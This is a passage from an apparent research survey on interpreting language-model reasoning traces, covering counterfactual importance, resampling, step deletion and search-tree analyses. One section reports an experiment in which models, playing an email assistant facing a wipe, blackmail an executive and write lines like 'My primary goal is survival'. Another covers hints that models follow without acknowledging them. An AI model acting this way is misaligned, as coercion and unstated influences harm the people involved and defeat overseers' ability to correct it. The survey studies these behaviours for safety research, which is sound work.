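There is much less evidence about repeated runs. Lee, Queen and Zou sampled up to five traces per model and problem but did not report how similar the moves were from run to run.

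Solution strategies recur. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with at least three workable approaches. Among 16 correct solutions to a problem, an LLM judge found on average only 1.5 to 2.3 different approaches, depending on the model and its training. Measures based on wording would miss this, because light rewording made two solutions with the same approach look less alike than two with different approaches. Extra runs can still add strategies, as they did on 20 problems in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), though with diminishing returns. Neither result shows that a model rejects the same option or backtracks at the same point each time.

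Stability across runs can also reflect habit. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 may solve a problem briefly in one run and struggle with it in the next, writing more when it struggles. QwQ and Qwen3 write traces of more constant length, however easily they reach the answer. Their trace length is more consistent across runs than R1's, but it does worse on the second test because it depends less on the state of the problem.

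### Is a model's fingerprint wording or order?

Lee, Queen and Zou trained a classifier to identify which of the 12 models had produced a trace. It was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. It mostly confused models within the same family. It attributed 41% of the traces from a Llama model trained on R1's output to a Qwen model trained the same way, which suggests that shared training can matter more than the base model.

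The classifier used 117 features describing the moves, such as their frequencies, transitions and run lengths, and another 8,000 describing the words in the opening phrases. The researchers gave no accuracy for the 117 alone, so the 79.9% cannot be attributed to the order of moves. The 117 also depend on wording, because the opening phrase determines each move's type.

Studies of ordinary answers, as opposed to reasoning traces, show how far wording alone can go. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), shuffling the words of each response barely reduced a classifier's accuracy, so word choice was enough without word order. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, removed cues step by step for eight models:

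| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 81% |
| Without first and last words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 67% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 56% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

Some patterns remain even after paraphrasing, but they could lie in the choice of content or leftover vocabulary as easily as in the structure of an argument. Some verbal habits are very specific. For example, *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) lists "Thus answer :" as typical of GPT-OSS-120B.

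Chen, Mao and colleagues come closest to separating actions from words, because their features describe what a model does, such as simulating code on an example. Their success suggests that part of the fingerprint lies in which actions a model takes and how often. But their classifier ignores the order of the actions. To isolate order, researchers would need to label the actions independently of their wording, then compare a classifier given the actions in sequence with one given the same actions shuffled. None of these studies included that comparison.

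### Do the moves predict right answers?

Lee, Queen and Zou call qualifying, hypothesizing and backtracking reflective, and the other four types committal. On easy problems, which more than two-thirds of the models solved, the share of committal passages exceeded the share of reflective ones by 44.2 percentage points in correct traces and 7.5 in incorrect ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect trace, the correct one had the larger gap 76% of the time. On hard problems, which fewer than a third of the models solved, the gap was 30.4 points in correct traces and 34.9 in incorrect ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The correct trace then had the larger gap 48% of the time, no better than chance.

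On hard problems, wrong traces contained relatively more inferring and less hypothesizing than right ones, a difference that the broad division does not show. It grew to 6.6 points by the end of the traces. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) used 16 traces per question and found that the share of steps in abandoned branches correlated with accuracy more strongly than length or the amount of reviewing did, including on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.

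A small network that read only the sequence of move types could also rank attempts at the same problem, placing a right attempt above a wrong one 70.1% of the time, or 66.4% when it read only the first half of the trace. Ranking attempts by how often "wait" appeared gave about 60%, and asking the original model to judge its own trace gave 51%. A different classifier with the opening phrases added did no better than the network. But the attempts came from all 12 models, so the network may partly have learned to recognise the stronger ones.

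Lee, Queen and Zou conclude from correlations that reflective moves harm performance on easy problems and help on hard ones. The correlations do not establish either claim. A model that is stuck on a problem most other models can solve will probably write "hmm" and "wait" more often, and will also fail more often, even if the reflection does no harm.

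## How can one tell which steps matter?

Neither correlations nor a step's wording can show whether the step had any effect. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give two sentences from one trace on a competition geometry problem. The first is "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup," and the second, 85 steps later, is "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." They let the model continue 50 times from just before and just after each step. The first step did not change the chance of reaching the trace's final answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

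A step may not matter because the model's answer is already settled, or because the step doesn't affect what the model writes next. It may also be a step the model would have written in almost every continuation anyway, so its appearance changes little. In the make-24 trace, this last reason probably applies to passage 6 (3 − 8/3 = 1/3), because fractions have already appeared in passage 5.

### Counterfactual importance

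*Thought Anchors* measures how much a sentence matters by comparing it with what the model would otherwise have written. In passage 5 of the make-24 trace, the model writes "Wait" and considers fractions. Suppose that 80 of 100 continuations from the end of that passage solve the puzzle (all the counts here are invented).

When the model continues from the end of passage 4 instead, it will often write passage 5 again in slightly different words. Suppose that in 100 of 200 continuations the model brings up fractions straight away, and 80 of those succeed. In the other 100 it does something else, such as trying more sums, and 50 succeed. The overall success rate is 130 in 200, or 65%. Comparing 80% with 65% would understate the effect of bringing up fractions, because half of the continuations counted in the 65% also do so. Excluding that half changes the comparison to 80% with 50%.

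The general formula is

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $S$ is the sentence, $T$ is what the model writes in its place, $A$ is the final answer when $S$ stays, and $A'$ is the final answer when $T$ replaces it. The condition $T \not\approx S$ keeps only replacements with a different meaning. A program judges this from embeddings, and counts two sentences as different if their similarity is below 0.8, the median in the data.

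$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which also went into the comparison of models' triplets. Here the sum runs over all possible answers, with natural logarithms. If "solved" and "not solved" are the only outcomes, passage 5 scores

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22$$

Without the filter, the score would have been only 0.06.

The KL divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt. If passage 5 had lowered the success rate from 80% to 50%, it would have received a similar score, 0.19. Du and colleagues object to this, and also to counting a shift from one wrong answer to another as importance. They instead use the advantage, a term from reinforcement learning for the chance of reaching the correct answer after the step minus the chance before it. For passage 5 that is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. They do not filter out repeats,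 so a step that the model almost always writes scores near zero even if the solution depends on it. They argue that such a step adds nothing new about where the trace is heading. That is reasonable, but the model may still need a step with zero advantage.

Filtering can also leave too few continuations to compare, because at some points nearly every replacement means the same as the original. If only 8 of 100 differ and 4 of those succeed, the 50% success rate is weak evidence, since a true rate of 80% would give 4 or fewer successes about 6% of the time. *Thought Anchors* warns that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten differing continuations.

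### Plans and doubts against calculations

*Thought Anchors* studies reasoning traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on R1's output. It uses ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. The model wrote 100 continuations from each sentence, up to the point in the trace where more than 98% of the continuations gave the same answer.

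GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Calculations made up 32.7%, recalled facts 20.1%, plans 15.5% and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, 14.0%. The other four types were setting up the problem, gathering results, checking earlier work and stating the answer.

Plans and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts, although the latter make up more than half of the text. The same was true of R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same problems. A likely reason is that a plan selects which calculations follow, and those then go much the same way each time. (Forced answering puts calculations first, because a model that has to answer right after stating a plan hasn't carried it out yet.)

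One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first got 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. Sentence 12 raises the possibility that a leading zero affects the count, which is the source of the error. Yet the model's chance of reaching 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal. Many readers would have picked sentence 12 as the turning point. Bogdan and Macar, who led the study, warn that people reading a trace often miss the sentences that matter most.

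The researchers use the same continuations to measure how one sentence affects a later one, by comparing how often something like the later sentence appears with and without the earlier one. A check can have a large effect without helping. In another trace, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers from 1 to 488. Rechecking its count of 4s in the hundreds place raised the probability of its final-answer sentence by 41 percentage points, but the answer was wrong. The hundreds count was already right, and the error was in the units place, where the model had counted 48 fours instead of 49.

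Two further methods use the model's internals. Its layers contain attention heads, components that read from earlier tokens, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among those tokens. Some heads, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrate their weight on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, uncertainty management and self-checks. Switching off the 512 most concentrated of the model's 1,920 heads cut its accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 other heads, matched by layer where possible, cut it to 37%. This is modest evidence that receiver heads are especially important, since losing about a quarter of any model's heads does a lot of damage. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it can receive, whatever its content.

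The last method, attention masking, hides one sentence from the later ones. Lee and colleagues found that its results poorly match a reader's view of how sentences are linked. Masking is meant to isolate a sentence's direct effect, whereas resampling captures its total effect, including any that passes through other sentences. But such gaps don't occur in normal use, so the model may be reacting to the disruption itself. The masking scores correlated only weakly with the resampling scores (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart).

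The three methods sometimes disagree. Self-checks receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have low counterfactual importance. Du and colleagues, using the advantage, found that uncertainty management and calculations were the types of step most likely to matter in correct traces from Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode. Two studies therefore support the importance of uncertainty management, but the low rank of calculations in the other study may depend on the model or the measure.

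Steps with a large effect of their own are rare. With Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of its steps on mathematics problems changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, and the share was even lower with the mode on. LLM judges could hardly identify these steps. The best judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Judges trained for the task did much better on incorrect traces, but reached only 10 to 20% of that maximum on correct ones.

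### Deleted steps that come back

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single trace is not enough to show what caused an answer or an action. A model may give a reason and then act on it in one trace, but take the same action in most traces without giving that reason. Resampling can detect this, but after a sentence is deleted, the model often restates its idea a few sentences later. Counterfactual importance checks only the sentence that replaces the deleted one, so it can miss the restated idea.

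The researchers therefore delete repeatedly. They remove the sentence and let the model continue, look for the closest match in the new text, and if it is close enough, resample from there. The number of rounds that the idea survives is its resilience. They then compute importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \geq i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

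The researchers used this to test whether the reasons a model states for an action influence that action. In a scenario adapted from work at Anthropic, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that an executive is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. Four open-weight models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their traces contained sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." For each model, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

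Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them changed little, with importance scores of 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two options near 50:50, a score of 0.002 is a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher.

The score for plans is hard to interpret. If nothing resembling "threaten to expose the affair" ever appears in a continuation, then almost by definition the model doesn't blackmail anyone in it. Selecting such continuations will make the plan look important even if the deleted sentence had no effect. The self-preservation result doesn't have this problem, because the same bias would have raised its score too.

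Even so, the experiment tests the sentences, not the motive. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt throughout, and the model can respond to them without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture internal representations and that the finding is not definitive. Still, the results show that a reader shouldn't explain the blackmail by quoting "My primary goal is survival."

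### On-policy and off-policy edits

Text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Much of the earlier research used off-policy edits, such as handwritten sentences. Macar and colleagues compared the two in traces about blackmail and whistleblowing, inserting sentences that express doubt, raise an ethical concern or suggest an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model or a different trace by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many candidates from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

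Off-policy insertions had small and unstable effects, whereas some on-policy insertions eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. In the blackmail traces, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after about a quarter of the off-policy insertions and 11% of the on-policy ones.

The model's input doesn't show who wrote each sentence, so on-policy sentences must work better because of what they say and how well they fit. One trace included speculation about how someone might get a passcode. The on-policy insertion "However, that's speculative" refers directly to that idea, and the model went on to a different plan. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. If an edit like this has no effect, the step may still matter, because the edit itself may have been poor.

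On-policy insertions had a much less clear advantage in mathematics. The model ignored 32% of them and only 9% of the handwritten insertions, although the on-policy ones had a slightly larger average effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Their warning about hand-edited text therefore applies mainly to open-ended choices.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) change the numbers in a step slightly, so that it still reads naturally, and measure how much less confident the model becomes in its original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too, to test whether it is sufficient. The second test is needed because two steps may each be enough to support the answer, in which case changing either one alone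 would have no effect and both would look useless. The final score is the average size of the two effects.

On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces and about 35% of those in Kimi-K2.6's scored 0.005 or less, meaning they changed the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point. These steps included some self-checks. But Zhao and colleagues make the model answer immediately after the step, so a plan's score leaves out most of its effect through later calculations. Sentence 13 of the binary-digits trace, for example, could score close to zero. The percentages therefore probably overstate how many steps have no influence.

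### Influence spread over many sentences

Methods that test one sentence at a time can miss an influence spread across a whole trace. Macar and colleagues studied this using multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model, again R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, noticeably more likely to give that answer. For each question, they selected a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and generated 100 continuations each time.

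The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces with a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning and regard it as real but biased reasoning, not a justification made up afterwards.

Du and colleagues got a compatible result when they asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge everyday moral conflicts. At least one step clearly changed the likely verdict in 58% of traces without a hint, but in only 15% of traces with a hint. In their example of a trace with a hint, the likely verdict was settled from the start. Because they used a different model and task from the other study, we can't tell from the two studies when a hint works gradually and when it works at once.

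In résumé screening, resampling is used differently because the aim is to learn what generally influences a model rather than what happened in one trace. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 500 traces for each combination of résumé and candidate name. They resampled only once from each sentence, grouped similar sentences, and averaged the change in the chance of an interview over each group. These averages reveal little about any individual trace. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by an average of 5.9 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the outcome was already settled by then.

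### Deleting tokens and steps

Researchers can also take a finished trace and find out how much of it the model needs in order to give the answer. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, delete tokens greedily, which means always making the deletion that costs least:

1. Delete each remaining token on its own, and compute how probable the model finds the result.
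2. Permanently delete the token whose removal lowers that probability least.
3. Repeat until the trace is as short as required.

The procedure can use the log probability of the answer alone, $\log P(A \mid Q, R_K)$, or of the shortened trace and the answer together, $\log P(R_K, A \mid Q)$, where $Q$ is the question, $R_K$ the remaining tokens and $A$ the answer. Ranking all the tokens of a 500-token trace takes 500 + 499 + … + 1 = 125,250 evaluations, so the procedure is practical only for short traces.

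On grade-school arithmetic problems, pruning removed pronouns and other references early and kept equations and symbols longest. It also removed sums written in words sooner than sums written in symbols. The order of deletion changed as the trace shrank, and a ranking made on the full trace predicted later deletions less well than an updated one. Weaker models trained on the shortened traces did better than ones trained on traces that four other methods had cut to the same length, so the remaining tokens carry much of what is useful.

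Greedy deletion and the resampling in *Thought Anchors* measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict that paper's finding that plans matter more than calculations. In the make-24 trace, greedy deletion would probably keep 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) and drop the remark about whole numbers, because a model that already has the formula can answer without it. Resampling tests whether the model would have found the formula without the remark. Greedy deletion therefore cannot show how a model arrived at its answer, and Singh and Hakkani-Tür say that their rankings are not causal explanations. They also studied only correct answers from ordinary models, and heavily shortened text is off-policy.

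Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleted whole steps from the traces of five reasoning models. They first removed any step that gave the answer away, since the model could have copied it. They then kept a deletion only if the model still answered correctly at least four times in five and still assigned the remaining text a fairly high probability. Between 18 and 31% of the steps were enough to meet both conditions, depending on the model and problem set.

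The order of deletion made surprisingly little difference. The researchers got those figures by deleting steps one after another, starting with those that least influenced the model's later predictions. Deleting in random order left 22 to 33%, and in one of the ten comparisons it left fewer steps than the informed order did. An order chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the text, did worse than random in all ten. If a random order works nearly as well as an informed one, a trace probably contains many small sets of steps that are each sufficient. Deleting one step will then often have no effect, and a step can belong to one of these sets without being indispensable.

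### Routes that text experiments cannot see

Changing the text shows whether a step affects the answer, but not how the model uses it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had Qwen3-4B follow chains of made-up facts and write down each intermediate name. When they replaced a name in the text, the model gave the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time. They then left the name in place and replaced only the activations at its tokens with activations from a run that used the other name. The model gave the new answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they replaced activations at random positions.

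They conclude that text edits overstate how often the model uses the written step in its computation. They may be right, but part of the gap could come from the replacement method, which changes one layer at a time. Even when they applied this method to the original fact in the prompt, the answer switched only 83% of the time.

An influence can also bypass the written steps. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied suggestions that two small models followed without acknowledging them, in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They trained a module to edit the activations so that the model behaved as if the prompt had been different, then looked at where the edits mattered. A substantial part of the suggestion's influence ran through activations at the question and at filler tokens. Resampling sentences would not reveal this, because the question stays the same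 in every continuation and a filler word has no meaning to replace.

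## Do models rule out options as a search does?

A search program rules out an option because of what would follow from it. Reasoning traces often read like such a search, listing candidates, consequences and rejections, so researchers have turned traces into trees to test whether models choose in the same way. They do so only partly. On some puzzles, models leave dead ends more often than chance would predict, but in a board game they wrote down most candidate moves without examining any of the opponent's possible replies. Models also often return to options they have already rejected.

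### Searching a tree

Suppose that a player in a two-player game is considering three moves, A, B and C. These candidates form the first level of a tree, the opponent's replies form the second, the player's answers form the third, and so on. A ply is a single move by one player. Breadth is the number of candidates, and depth is the number of plies the tree looks ahead. A scoring rule gives each position a value from the player's point of view (the numbers are invented):

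| Candidate | Value right after the move | Values after the opponent's replies | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 and 2 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | none examined | 0 |

Minimax is the standard way to pass values up the tree. It takes the highest value where the player moves and the lowest where the opponent moves, since the opponent will pick the reply worst for the player. A looks best at first but is therefore worth −4, so the player should choose B. A program that examined B first could prune A, in the original sense of the term, by stopping work on it as soon as it found the reply worth −4, because B already guarantees 1.

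A model can drop an option in three ways. It can reject the option in words, start on it and move on without stating a conclusion, or never write it down, as with any legal move missing from the table.

### Trees from a board game

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose this game because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess. They could analyse only the 14 models whose full traces were available, a total of 9,696 traces.

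GPT-5 read each trace and built a tree of the moves the model considered. A person did the same for 140 traces. The two trees matched exactly in 75% of them, and most of the others differed by one move. GPT-5 made more mistakes at deeper levels, but it added about as many moves as it missed, so the depth figures should be roughly right.

The trees were wide and shallow. The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. The 140 traces that a person transcribed contained 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies to them, so at least three-quarters of the candidates had no reply. Earlier research estimated that people playing the same game search 4 to 6 plies deep, and that experts search deeper. That research inferred depth from the moves people chose, so its estimates include lookahead they never put into words. The figure for models covers only what they wrote,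 so the comparison is loose.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. When Chen and colleagues predicted win rates from breadth and depth together, only breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025, compared with p = 0.82 for depth). But breadth and depth tend to rise together, and with only 14 models the analysis can't exclude a modest benefit from depth. GPT-OSS-120B also won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, which is good evidence that longer reasoning helps. The researchers take this as causal evidence that search improves play, but the setting may also lengthen other parts of the trace, such as the reading of the board.

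### Four rules for predicting the move

To find out whether models use the deeper moves they write down, the researchers compared four rules for predicting each model's choice. All four use a scoring function $h(s)$, which adds up patterns on the board, such as two or three pieces in a row, with weights fitted to the model's own moves. Three of the rules are versions of one formula:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \times \begin{cases} \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the model is to move} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move} \end{cases}$$

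Here $s'$ runs over the positions that follow $s$ in the tree, and a position with nothing after it simply has the value $h(s)$.

- The full-tree rule sets $\gamma = 1$, which is minimax.
- The myopic rule sets $\gamma = 0$, so it scores only the position right after each candidate.
- The discount rule chooses the $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that best fits the model's moves.
- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and applies $h$ to every legal move.

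The softmax formula then turns the values into probabilities. In the example above, the myopic rule gives A 88%, while the full-tree rule gives A 0.5% and B 73%. A model that kept playing A in such positions would fit the myopic rule far better than the full-tree rule. Under the discount rule, A is more probable than B when $\gamma$ is below about 0.29.

The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the right move, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general set of board patterns, the myopic rule again fitted better for every model, but $\gamma$ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three of them, so those three may have made some use of deeper moves.

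Chen and colleagues conclude that models generate deep lookahead but fail to act on it. The myopic rule's fit to the models' moves is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the rule's scoring function already counts threats. If a move leaves the opponent with three in a row and an open end, the rule can give it a low score without considering any reply. A model that wrote out the losing reply and rejected the move for that reason would make the same choice.

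The full-tree rule may also be at a disadvantage. An opponent's reply usually makes the position worse for the player, so a candidate tends to lose value once the tree contains replies to it. In the example, B falls from 3 to 1 while the unexamined C stays at 0. If models write the most replies for the moves they are most likely to play, the rule will lower the values of those moves. The fitted weights can offset only part of this effect.

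### What happens when researchers delete a move?

The trimming experiment is more direct. For three of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the candidate it discusses and how far ahead it looks. Chen and colleagues then deleted some paragraphs and made the model answer immediately from the rest. The table gives the percentage of turns in which each model's move changed. The deletions in every row include the paragraphs announcing the final decision, but deleting those alone changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

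| Text deleted | Chosen move | Largest unchosen branch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Branch except paragraphs that mention only the model's own candidate moves | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| As above, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

The text about the chosen move clearly affects the model's choice. But deleting the whole branch removes every paragraph that considers the move, including comparisons with other moves, so the remaining trace discusses only the alternatives. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model changes its move because the arguments for it are gone or just because the trace no longer includes it as an option. Even after the deletion, the models kept their original move in 40 to 68% of turns. They may have found it again from the board or from the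 opening paragraphs about threats, which the researchers left in place.

The tiny effect of deleting an unchosen branch is just as ambiguous. Suppose a model rejected move A because of a strong reply. Deleting the whole branch removes the reason against A, but it also removes the proposal to play A, so the model still has little reason to play it. A better test of pruning would keep the sentence that proposes A and delete only the reply that refutes it. If the model then played A, that would suggest the refutation had ruled it out.

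Restoring the shallow paragraphs puts the move back among the options, but it may also restore verdicts, such as that a move looks strong, which the model could have reached by looking ahead. The result shows that the model hardly needs the deeper text once it has written the verdict. It doesn't show whether the deeper text shaped that verdict, which resampling from an earlier point could test. The last row also restores only part of the lookahead, because it leaves out paragraphs that mention a candidate and a reply together.

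### Moves that never appear in the trace

On a board with 30 empty cells, a model that writes down two candidate moves has already dropped the other 28 without mentioning them. It can reject only one more in writing, since it has to play the other. For such a model, the main pruning decision is which candidates to write down.

Chen and colleagues measured this by how much better the myopic rule, which is given the candidate moves, predicts the chosen move than the no-tree rule does. The gain was much smaller for models that consider more moves. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the researchers kept only turns in which the chosen move was among the candidates, so a short list always narrowed the options a lot. The chance of guessing the move at random would rise from 1 in 30 to 1 in 2 with a list of two moves, but only to 1 in 15 with a list of 15. They also left out turns with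 a single candidate, in which silent pruning had removed every alternative.

The gain therefore shows where most of the narrowing happens, but not whether the model weighed the missing moves in its activations.

### Dead ends and live branches in puzzles

In some puzzles, a program can work out whether a dropped option could still have succeeded. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen3-8B on make-24 puzzles, logic grids and planning problems. A language model labels what each step does, such as deriving a result or rejecting a hypothesis. A program then builds the tree and calculates whether a correct solution can still be reached from each point. In the make-24 trace, 3 × 8 is a dead branch because there is no way to use the leftover numbers and still end at 24. If the model had given up after 8 ÷ 3, it would have abandoned a branch that could still lead to 24.

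| | Logic grids | Make-24 | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches that leave a dead branch | 76% | 71% | 60% |
| Live branches dropped, then revisited | 43% | 71% | 22% |
| Live branches wrongly rejected, then revisited | 21% | 18% | 1.5% |

If a model switched branches at random, the share of its switches that left dead branches would be about the same as the share of tokens it spent on them. In make-24, dead branches take up between 32% and 58% of the tokens, depending on whether the trace finishes and how one counts steps that contain a failure. The share of switches that leave dead branches is higher, at 71%, so the model's switching seems to depend on the state of the problem. The same holds for the logic grids, but not clearly for planning. The comparison is rough because it compares a share of switches with a share of tokens. In make-24, much of the effect may also come from something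 simple, such as checking whether a finished calculation gives 24.

Words like "alternatively" are a poorer sign that the model has found a dead end. Only 47% of the make-24 switches that contained such a word left a dead branch, which is no better than random switching would give.

The model usually drops live branches without explicitly rejecting them. This was true of more than 80% of the live branches it dropped in both make-24 and the logic grids. It was also much less likely to return to a live branch it had wrongly rejected than to one it had left without a rejection. Writing a rejection may make the model less likely to return, or the model may write rejections when it is already less likely to return. Deleting the rejections and resampling would help distinguish these explanations.

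Rejections are not final either. In 82% of make-24 traces, the model resumed work on at least one option it had rejected, nearly always without saying so, and in most cases the option could not in fact lead to 24. In one puzzle with the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 3, it rejected (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) because the result is 30. Three steps later it tried (2 × 3) × (2 + 3), which is the same calculation with the numbers in each bracket reversed. A search program that keeps a list of closed branches would not do this. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) likewise argues that reasoning models do not explore possible solutions systematically, and that this hurts them more as problems get harder.

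The figures for dropped live branches are the least certain. Four experts confirmed only 32% of the steps that Li and colleagues had labelled as abandoning a live option. Some of the disagreement may be the experts' error, because the text rarely shows whether an option was still workable, whereas the program can calculate it. Some may also come from cases where the model hadn't actually left the branch.

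### Do abandoned branches lead to wrong answers?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, gave the name underthinking to the habit of leaving a promising line of thought too early. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the reasoning models they studied switched between lines of thought far more often in wrong responses than in right ones. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one line of thought that could have led to the right answer. Their underthinking score for a wrong response is the share of its text that comes after the first correct line of thought:

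$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $c$ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct line. A response with no correct line scores 0, and a model's score is the average over all its wrong responses. In the paper's example, the first correct line ends after 411 of 7,681 tokens, which gives a score of about 0.95.

Judging errors may have inflated the 70% figure. Two language models, given the correct answer, judged whether each line of thought could lead to it. In a check, this method wrongly approved about 18% of incorrect lines. If such errors were independent, a response with seven lines of thought, all wrong, would have a 75% chance of containing at least one approved line ($1 - 0.818^7$). The example response has 25 lines of thought. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found more premature switching in wrong answers and on harder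 problems, but this is again a correlation, and a model may switch more because its attempts are failing.

Li and colleagues found little sign that leaving a live branch leads to wrong answers. Among traces of the same length on the same type of task, those with an abandoned live branch had about the same odds of ending wrong as those without one (odds ratio 1.07, 95% interval 0.95 to 1.20). This comparison may hide some of the harm if abandoning a branch makes the trace longer and longer traces fail more often. The main drawback was delay, as the model typically worked elsewhere for about a fifth of the trace before it returned or finished. Wrong answers were more closely tied to steps that didn't follow from what the model had already established.

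Wang and colleagues also penalized words that signal a switch of approach, and the model's accuracy improved. This suggests that the model was switching too often overall, but it doesn't show that most of its switches were mistakes. The penalty will also discourage a model from leaving dead branches.

A branch can do harm by staying in the text after the model has left it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* tested this on wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B. The researchers cut each trace at the end of a failed branch and let the model continue eight times, with the branch either left in or deleted:

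| Model and branch | Right answers with the branch | Without it | With a short summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

In a search program, a rejected branch has no further influence on the others, but here it lowered the success rate by 8 to 14 percentage points. These traces had all ended in wrong answers, so their failed branches were probably more harmful than average. Still, the result contrasts with four-in-a-row, where deleting the largest unchosen branch changed almost nothing. The most likely reason is that the four-in-a-row models had to answer immediately, so there was no later reasoning for a failed branch to mislead.

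### Is it better to explore widely?

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, built trees from traces on mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Their tool, LCoT2Tree, uses a language model to summarise the solution as a numbered list of stages. The tool then splits the trace at words such as "Wait" and matches each piece to the stages. A piece that moves to a later stage continues the current branch, and any other piece starts a new one. Depth in these trees therefore means progress through the solution, not how far ahead the model looks.

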